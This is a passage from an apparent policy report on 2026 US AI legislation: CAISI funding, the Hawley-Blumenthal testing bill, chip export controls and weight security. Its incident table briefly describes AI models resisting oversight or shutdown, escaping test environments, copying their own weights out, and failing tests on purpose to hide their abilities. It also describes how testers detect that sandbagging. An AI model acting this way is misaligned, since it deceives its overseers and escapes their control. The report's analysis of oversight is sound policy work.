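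Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put the higher figure in their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a much broader bill that would also preempt some state AI laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office gives the figure as $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029. That is ten times the center's current funding and, judging by the Associated Press comparison, a little more than the British institute's budget. At $20 million, the center would have about a quarter of the British budget. Both figures are authorizations, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

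The draft would let CAISI hire "critical technical experts" under special rules and pay them above the ordinary federal scale, much as Romney's bill would have done for its new office. CAISI could also charge fees to large frontier developers and the private auditors it would license. The fees would reduce its dependence on yearly appropriations, though it would rely more on money from the industry it evaluates.

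Under either bill, closing the center would take another act of Congress. The Great American AI Act would solve fewer of the center's other problems. The Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director, and the bill's summary doesn't mention any requirement to give CAISI models to test or any requirement for CAISI to publish its findings. Other bills, including the SAFE AI Act, would give CAISI regulatory powers.

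### Helping companies and policing them

CAISI is officially the industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing. Those who want to keep testing voluntary can point out that companies have given CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards off, which they might be slower to do if it could fine them or delay a product. The testers also learn about new capabilities early, and developers can fix problems without a legal fight.

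A center that relies on AI companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid upsetting them. When the White House was considering a new review system, Tech Policy Press argued that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. Working with contractors such as Scale AI doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025.

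In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists calls for a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, complaining that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. This overlooks CAISI's own tests, but the center publishes so few results on American models that the public can seldom use them to check a company's claims. Separating the jobs would probably work best if the testers had a legal right to access the models. Without that right, companies might let a stricter and more independent CAISI test fewer models.

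### Commerce, Energy or the intelligence agencies

Commerce has the existing agreements, NIST's reputation for technical neutrality, and staff who can publish their methods for other scientists to check. The Energy Department has nuclear expertise and large computers, the main advantages Romney's group saw in 2024. Congress could use both departments. The Great American AI Act would have Energy and NIST run a testing program together, with the national laboratories normally charging for their help.

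The intelligence agencies have become a more serious alternative since Mythos. Tech Policy Press, citing the New York Times, wrote that the White House discussed in 2026 having the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence oversee model reviews. The NSA probably knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does, and it can compare a model's abilities with what foreign governments are doing. But it also uses software flaws to spy, so it may want to keep quiet about a flaw that a model finds. Its work is also mostly secret, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether its reviews were careful.

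The White House has meanwhile formed closer ties with CAISI without moving it to another agency. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the connection could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be right. No statute defines the center's independence, so its staff have little legal basis for resisting pressure to change a finding.

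## The Hawley-Blumenthal bill for compulsory testing

CAISI can test an American company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want to make testing compulsory and give the job to the Energy Department.

### From a license to a test

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal started with a much broader plan. Their September 2023 framework called for an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses. To qualify, a company would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have had to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

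The framework put nearly as much weight on liability. The text from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would have let both victims and the regulator sue AI companies over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. It would also have made clear that AI companies cannot use Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. A public database would have recorded serious AI incidents.

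Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The plan took two years and came out as separate bills. In July 2025, he and Hawley introduced a bill on personal data and copyrighted work in AI training. On September 29, they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which dealt with testing. A day later, Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin of Illinois addressed liability in the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). None of the three bills would create the licensing body, but under S. 2938 the Energy Department would advise Congress on whether to have one.

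### Who must take part

S. 2938 covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to enact a joint resolution to approve it, so the threshold would be about as hard to update as the one in Romney's bill.

Under the bill, developers include anyone who designs, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system, and anyone who has taken steps to start training one. The department could therefore ask about a model long before its release. In principle, it could have examined OpenAI's models before the test that went wrong in July 2026. But it would have needed to know what to ask for, because the bill does not require companies to report incidents, and an internal test does not count as deployment.

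Developers would have to take part in the testing program and give the department the materials it requests for the tests. These could include the model's code, training data, weights and architecture, and the software that runs it. The bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered model without meeting both requirements, and deployment includes publishing the weights for anyone to download.

### What the department would test for

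The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program. It would run standardized and classified tests, and its "red teams" would have to be as good at jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) as a sophisticated attacker. It would also arrange assessments by outside groups where feasible. The tests would measure the likelihood of what the bill calls "adverse AI incidents".

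| Incident | Meaning in the bill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The system breaks its instructions or rules, exceeds its intended scope, pursues other goals, or resists oversight or shutdown | An agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's servers |
| Weaponization | A foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the government might use the system as a weapon | A terrorist group asks a chatbot why its attempt to grow a pathogen failed |
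| Threat to infrastructure | The system endangers the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure | A model exploits a flaw in the software that controls a power grid |
| Social and economic harm | "Significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" | Employers replace a large share of an occupation within a year |
| Scheming | The system deceives the people who design or operate it | A model fails a hacking test on purpose to hide its ability |
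| Attempt | An unsuccessful try at any of these | A firewall stops an agent from copying its own weights to an outside server |

Some of the risks covered by the bill are much easier to test for than others. Testers can look for scheming by giving a model the same exam twice, the second time with a document suggesting that a high score will lead to restrictions on the model. A large drop in the score is evidence that the model is hiding what it can do. No comparable experiment exists for effects on the labor market, because those effects depend on who buys the model and how they use it after release.

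The definition of loss of control is also very broad. It covers a chatbot that ignores its developer's instruction to keep answers short, because the chatbot has behaved "contrary to its instruction". The department would have to separate trivial cases from serious ones for its count of incidents to be useful.

### Measuring first and legislating afterwards

The bill would also require the Energy Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, within 360 days of enactment. In it, the secretary would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing continuously, and advise on whether oversight requires a new agency. The secretary would update the plan at least once a year, and the testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

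The plan would also have to consider artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. If tests suggested that such a system was likely, the department would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". This clause, which Reason called ominous, would not allow the government to take over a company.

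Congress has good reason to measure AI's dangers before writing rules, since the dispute over Romney's bill suffered from a lack of evidence. Companies test their own models in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. Uniform government tests would show which dangers are growing fastest and which are exaggerated, and Congress could then write narrower rules. MacKenzie explained in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, endorsed the bill partly because it would produce such data.

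The schedule is tight, however. If the department took the full 90 days to start, it would have about nine months to test the models, analyze the results and write the plan. Measuring rare failures also takes many trials. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure would therefore be consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day would fail at 3,000 of them. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model cannot tell the two apart.

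Evidence from actual use would help. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has said that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", and wants the government to collect reports of harmful events too, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The senators' 2023 framework included both incident reporting and a public database, and it is hard to understand why they left both out of a bill whose main purpose is to gather evidence.

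More seriously, if a test in the sixth month showed that a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the department could tell the developer and Congress but could not stop the release. Congress would also have no duty to act on the plan. Two years after the House task force's report, it had still not passed a general law on frontier models.

Measuring first made more sense in 2025 than it does now, because CAISI and its British counterpart have since published detailed measurements and AI agents have attacked real companies. The bill's own supporters now want more than measurement. On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, neither of which S. 2938 would provide.

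### The cost of ignoring the law

The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. A company that refused to hand over its weights, released the model anyway and sold it for 60 days before complying would owe at least $60 million.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $20 billion at the end of 2025. A company of that size would take in about $3.3 billion over the 60 days, so the minimum fine would be 1.8 percent of its revenue for that period. If the new model brought in only a tenth of that revenue, the fine would still be just 18 percent of what the model earned.

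The minimum fine seems too small to hurt the largest companies or to stop them from treating it as a cost of doing business, although Biometric Update judged that the fine would do both. But the bill sets no maximum, whereas Romney's bill capped fines at $1 million a day. A company that openly broke a federal law would also risk losing cautious customers, including the government. The fine would be hardest on a nonprofit that gave away a large open-weight model, because the nonprofit would owe the same $60 million without any sales to pay it from.

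### No standard for passing

The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release. A developer whose model failed every test could still release it, provided the developer had taken part in the testing program and given the department what it asked for. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) incorrectly reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met "required safety criteria", and PYMNTS and Reason described it in similar terms.

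Critics nonetheless see a hidden power to block releases. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", Reason reported. His criticism has some basis, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and provides no appeal, so the department could keep a model off the market by continuing to request material. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, similarly concluded that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory power but creates "a de facto regulatory scheme".

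The same vagueness could make the program very weak. An Energy Secretary who opposed regulation could ask companies for almost nothing, and nearly all of them would then comply. This is a real possibility because the secretary answers to the president. When the senators introduced the bill, FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted it with the administration's AI Action Plan, which put innovation ahead of safety.

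The sponsors say the bill is meant to inform. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Hawley's office, promises "common-sense testing and oversight" so that Congress and the public can learn about the risks. That is a fair reason not to set a passing score before anyone knows what the tests will find, but it does not explain why the bill lacks deadlines like those in Romney's bill. The test reports go to the companies and the plan goes to Congress, and the bill does not require the department to publish any results.

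### The Energy Department as the testing site

The Energy Department's laboratories have the nuclear expertise and large computers that Romney's group valued, as well as staff with security clearances and secure buildings for the classified tests the bill requires. NIST would have to borrow much of this.

But the department would have to start quickly, and the bill provides no new funding, so the program would compete with the department's other work for staff and computers. CAISI already has testing agreements with the leading developers, and the Energy Department would need to build similar relationships under a law that lets it demand the developers' most valuable secrets. Biometric Update also expected civil liberties groups and the industry to question why an energy agency, rather than an independent commission, should control access to the market.

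Theft of the model weights is a separate danger. If the department asked every frontier developer for a copy, a spy who got into one government site could steal the best models of several companies at once. Every extra copy adds to the risk, however well the department guards it, and the bill has no rules for storing weights or deleting them after a test.

The bill lets the department request only what the program needs, and many tests need only access to a model running on the developer's computers with the safeguards off, rather than a copy of it. Copies would still be useful for some classified work, because the test questions may be too secret to send to a company. The sponsors could reduce the danger a good deal by making on-site testing the normal method and requiring the department to justify each copy.

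### The push for a vote in September 2026

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Hawley does not sit on, and made little progress. Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee became its second cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that Blackburn, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, might have enough influence to get the bill considered. At the start of that summer, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still showed no action since the bill's introduction.

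The summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation improved the bill's chances. In mid-September, the sponsors wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They argued that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the threat to computer networks, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

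Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who controlled the chamber's schedule, was open to some kind of law. He said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). But Rozen reported for Reuters that he was working on a different bill with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, and Cruz chaired the committee that had S. 2938. The bill's prospects were even worse in the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that members would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

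Hawley soon returned to liability, announcing a bill on September 29 that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. At a hearing Hawley chaired the next day, it was Blumenthal who urged support for S. 2938, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Most of the other Republicans on the panel stressed competition with China.

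Public reports show no committee or floor vote on S. 2938 by early December. After the bill expires in January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Senate under Democratic control. Federal testing has other supporters in the Senate. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, included it in her own AI framework in October (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In a November 19 letter that did not mention S. 2938, John Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI and asked the next majority leader for a "day-one plan" that would support independent evaluation of models (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

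## Bills on chip exports and the security of AI companies

While S. 2938 waited in committee, Congress came close to passing bipartisan measures to keep American AI chips out of China. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill, including three chip measures, as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The House could vote on the bill that week.

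Members of Congress who disagree about regulating American companies can still agree about China. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing on December 3 that she wants to rein in AI development generally. Whatever people thought of that, she said, she had not met a single American who would let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said that anyone looking for bipartisanship had found it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

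Export controls are also easier for skeptical Republicans to support than compulsory testing. They place few restrictions on American developers, and they need no new regulator because the Commerce Department has run them for decades. Most of the cost falls on the few companies that sell chips and chipmaking machines. But those companies lobby hard, and they defeated the first of these bills in 2025.

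### How Chinese developers get American chips

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a company that wants a license to ship a listed chip to China must name the buyer and the intended use. The Commerce Department consults the Defense, State and Energy departments, then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. The license requirement also applies to resales, so a Malaysian company that resells a listed chip to China needs a license too.

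Commerce ranks chips mainly by total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, does about 2,250 trillion and scores 36,000. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that the Trump administration licensed some H200 sales to China in May 2026. The administration has tried to keep the B200 out of China.

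Smugglers usually go through a third country. A front company in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia orders servers, declares that it will use them itself, and then ships them on under a false description. In December 2025, the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by relabeling them with an invented brand. Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024.

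A Chinese developer can avoid importing chips by renting thousands of them in a Southeast Asian data center. It sends its code and training data over the internet, then downloads the trained model's weights. Export rules covered the shipment of a chip but generally treated renting time on it as a service, which needed no license.

### The main chip bills

Each of the main bills tries to close a different route.

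| Bill | What it would control | Lead sponsors | Votes | Place in the defense bill of December 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Where chips go after export | Tom Cotton (R) | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–0, March 2026 | Included |
| GAIN AI Act | Who gets to buy first | Jim Banks (R), John Moolenaar (R) | Passed the Senate in 2025 as part of the defense bill | Not among the three chip measures |
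| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales to China and other adversaries | Jim Banks (R), Elizabeth Warren (D) | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–2, January 2026 | Included |
| Remote Access Security Act | Renting chips over the internet | Mike Lawler (R), Dave McCormick (R) | Full House, 369–22, January 2026 | A license requirement for remote access |
| MATCH Act | Machines that make chips | Pete Ricketts (R), Chuck Schumer (D) | House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a version | Included in a softer form |

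#### Location checks

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with one. One method is to have a server at a known location send the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key. It also can't locate a chip that stays offline, though a missing reply would be a good reason to send an inspector.

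The bill doesn't require this method. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved would give Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and would let it accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a data center with advance notice of an audit could hide what it has done, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on surprise inspections. The criticism is sound, but the bill sets only a minimum, so Commerce could order random inspections.

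The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders in September that the bill would feed a perception that American products "cannot be trusted". That worry has some basis, because Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to ask whether its H20 chip had a back door. But Nvidia weakened the argument on November 30, when it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must install software that can track the chips for US government audits, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

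#### Priority for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act would require a company seeking a license to export chips to China to certify that American buyers had priority for the same chips, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The idea appeals to people who care little about China's military but worry that American startups cannot get enough chips. However, it restricts exports only while chips are scarce, because a seller that has filled every American order can truthfully certify that it did so and export the rest.

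The Senate passed the measure in its 2025 defense bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it. Banks' office says the administration put the measure's core principles into the January 2026 rule that governs H200 sales. One of those principles is also in the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require Commerce to certify that a sale to China would not reduce the supply of chips for American buyers.

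#### Congressional review of sales

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April by three Republicans and three Democrats, goes much further. It would require a license for every advanced data center chip sold to a company that is located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or whose ultimate parent is based there, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by buying through a Malaysian subsidiary. The bill would also cancel existing licenses.

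The bill's thresholds would make it harder for chipmakers to avoid controls by designing chips that score just below a limit. Nvidia built the H20 for China with a score just under 2,400, one of the thresholds in the export rules. The bill would also cover any chip that can move 1,400 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, which would include the H20, at about 4,000. For the strictest category, the bill sets a score of 21,000, which is above the H200's score and below the B200's. Chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 can fall into that category with a score of only 4,800, so Nvidia could not avoid it by designing a new chip that scores 20,900.

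At least 30 days before approving a license, Commerce would have to send two congressional committees the application, the quantity and the buyer's name. It would also have to certify that the buyer has not helped and will not help the Chinese military or intelligence services. The wait would double to 60 days for applications that reach Congress in the summer, when members are often away.

This review would give Congress limited power, because since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a measure that the president may veto. Supporters such as FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, want Congress to treat chip exports like foreign military sales. Congress tried to block several arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.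 The certifications would probably matter more than the review, because an official would have to sign a claim that investigators could later check.

#### Remote access

The AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced restricts chip exports based on who receives the chip. A data center in Singapore with a Singaporean owner could therefore buy chips freely and rent them to a Chinese developer. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by extending the 2018 export law to the use of controlled chips over the internet.

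The Commerce Department acted before Congress did, with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the rule regulates the chips rather than the rental of computing power, data center owners have a strong reason to find out who their customers are. It will still be hard to enforce against customers who rent small amounts from many data centers or who rent through a front company.

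Commerce can also withdraw the rule. It dropped a much broader Biden-era rule on chip exports in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. The defense bill would make Commerce require licenses for remote access, and a later administration could not drop that requirement without Congress.

#### Chipmaking equipment

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, especially those made by the Dutch company ASML. It would have the Commerce and State departments press allied governments to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's companies. The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, Faisal writes.

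An earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under Biden, told Reuters that the new version would still stop exports of several critical machines that China can buy today.

### The defense bill and the Nvidia hearings

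In July 2026, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, agreed to put the Chip Security, AI OVERWATCH and MATCH acts into a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three as separate bills, according to an article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Supporters therefore had to persuade House leaders to accept the Senate's package, and American Compass, a conservative think tank, organized a letter asking them to do so.

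Banks made his bill easier for Republicans to support by presenting it as loyalty to President Trump. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), his office said the bill "codifies President Trump's restrictions". Democrats presented the same measures as a check on Trump. When Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Schumer accused Trump of bargaining away export controls. The White House called its controls the most rigorous in modern history. By then the Senate had postponed its defense bill until after the election.

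The measures gained new momentum in November after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had not disclosed a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. House investigators questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, and the Senate Banking Committee held a public hearing two days later.

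Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang conceded to Scott that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time Huang had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and denied sharing sensitive information. Both claims could be true, since a seller can follow every rule and still lose track of a chip once it has been resold. The Chip Security Act addresses this problem.

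Banks also accused Nvidia of changing its position, saying it had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and now claimed to support it. On the day of the hearing, Scott approved adding the three bills to the defense bill, the last sign-off that negotiators needed. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

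Chip provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to McGuire. If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban would last until about June 2028, by which time Nvidia plans to be selling at least one newer generation. The House and the Senate must still pass the bill, and Trump must sign it.

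### The dispute over whether controls slow China

Supporters of the controls can quote Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. More recently, unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centers. The report about Moonshot is second-hand, but it concerns the kind of access that the November rule tries to block.

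China's own production of AI chips has been small. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia, by comparison, sells millions a year. Huawei's Chinese manufacturers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which is the best argument for the MATCH Act. Banning only chip exports would give China a reason to make its own chips while still letting it buy equipment to make them.

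Opponents say the controls have already created a rival. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and called the controls a failure. Former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) similarly warned in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the new provisions would harm the American chip industry. Huawei's sales in Nvidia's place fund research on its next chips and give Chinese programmers a reason to write software for them. Beijing's stated objection is that the measures threaten global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

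However, China was already seeking its own chips before the controls. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the US first broadly restricted AI chip exports. The controls probably increased demand for Huawei's products, but ending the restrictions would not have stopped China's effort to replace Nvidia.

Both sides can also cite the most recent sales figures. After the US government licensed sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia found few buyers there, and those sales brought in less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Chinese companies may have good enough chips of their own, Beijing may have discouraged them from buying American ones, or they may prefer to rent or smuggle better chips. The figures fit all three explanations, but an effective ban on smuggling and remote access would make it possible to distinguish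 them, because demand for the H200 would then rise if Chinese chips were inadequate.

The evidence that export controls slow Chinese developers in the short run is stronger than the evidence that the controls help China, though nobody has measured the size of the delay. CAISI estimates that Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. Some of that closeness may come from loopholes, including distillation. Distillation means training a model on a rival's answers, which takes far less computing power than matching the rival independently.

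Chip controls also do not restrict Chinese models that anyone can already download. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting such models because they are cheap, adaptable and good. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called this adoption a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models.

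The risk depends on how a company uses the model. A company that runs the weights on its own servers does not have to send any data to China, but it might still inherit hidden flaws or come to depend on a foreign supplier. A ban in sensitive places is a proportionate response to these risks. But without a comparable American model at a similar price, a broader ban would mostly raise costs for American startups.

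### Guidance against theft and sabotage

Export controls lose much of their value if a foreign intelligence service can steal the weights of an American model. Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona) have introduced the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, which would direct the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced models from theft, sabotage and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. House members have introduced a companion bill.

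The guidance would cover the whole life of a model, including its development, training and supply chain, and would explain how to detect intruders and recover from attacks. The NSA would have to consult outside experts and visit facilities. It would report to the congressional intelligence committees after 180 days and again a year later, with a public version of each report.

This bill defines the models it covers by what they can do, unlike the bills that use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Covered models include those that match or surpass human experts in cyber operations, in work related to CBRN weapons, or in improving themselves. This definition will not go out of date as training becomes more efficient, but a company may not know whether its model is covered until it has tested the finished version, and a spy could have copied the model by then. This drawback matters less than it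 would in a regulation because the guidance is voluntary.

The NSA knows how foreign spies work because it does similar work itself, and a company could not easily buy that knowledge. But a developer in a hurry could ignore the NSA's advice, whereas the FRONTIER Act, an audit bill, would require developers to secure model weights. Public reports show no floor vote on the Young-Kelly bill.

### Antitrust protection for sharing risks

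Companies may also need to warn one another about threats, such as a group of accounts that one developer has found distilling its model. Lawyers worry that sharing this information could violate antitrust law. They worry more about agreements to delay a product, because competitors who jointly hold back products may be restraining trade.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (S. 5105), introduced on July 23, 2026, would address this. AIP's page on the bill lists one Republican cosponsor and no action since its introduction. Ten days earlier, Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff of California had filed an amendment to the defense bill under almost the same title. The amendment would protect two kinds of cooperation (Congressional Record, 2026).

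Companies could exchange information or help one another in good faith to reduce a serious AI security risk. The listed risks include help with CBRN or cyber weapons, theft by a foreign adversary, and a model that evades its developer's control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's training, testing or release for the same reason, but they would first have to tell the Attorney General in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

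The second kind of cooperation is more unusual. A company that wants to pause may hesitate for fear that its rivals will continue, and an agreement would remove that fear. But the agreement could also be cover for a cartel, in which leading developers call a rival's cheaper product dangerous or postpone their own costly upgrades. The amendment guards against this by requiring that security be essentially the agreement's only purpose. If someone sued, the company would have to prove in court that it met this requirement, and the Attorney General could ask a judge to stop the arrangement.

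Those limits make abuse harder but also reduce the protection. A company would still have to defend itself in court before it could rely on the exemption, so a cautious lawyer might advise against any agreement. The public would not learn of an agreement from the government, because the notices would be exempt from disclosure. Advance approval from the Attorney General would give companies more certainty and have a public official decide whether an agreement qualifies.

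Semafor's Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in that year's defense bill. An older exemption, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that exchange information about cyberattacks, but it expires in December 2026 unless Congress acts. The House's original defense bill would have extended it through 2035. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported that extension in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

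### Planning bodies in the defense bills

Congress has found it easier to tell the Pentagon to plan for advanced AI than to regulate its developers. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defense officials. According to Lawfare, the committee must forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing, and propose ways to reduce the risks. It must also plan for artificial general intelligence. The final act does not define that term, but an earlier version described it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence at most cognitive tasks.

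The same act set up a team to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses, and required the department to write security requirements for contractors that supply advanced AI. Those requirements could apply to the leading developers through their defense contracts. The negotiated bill for 2027 would add a pilot program to test automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems. The steering committee has no power over private companies, but Congress could learn from its forecasts which dangers the military expects and how soon.

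## The 2026 executive orders and the accord with six companies

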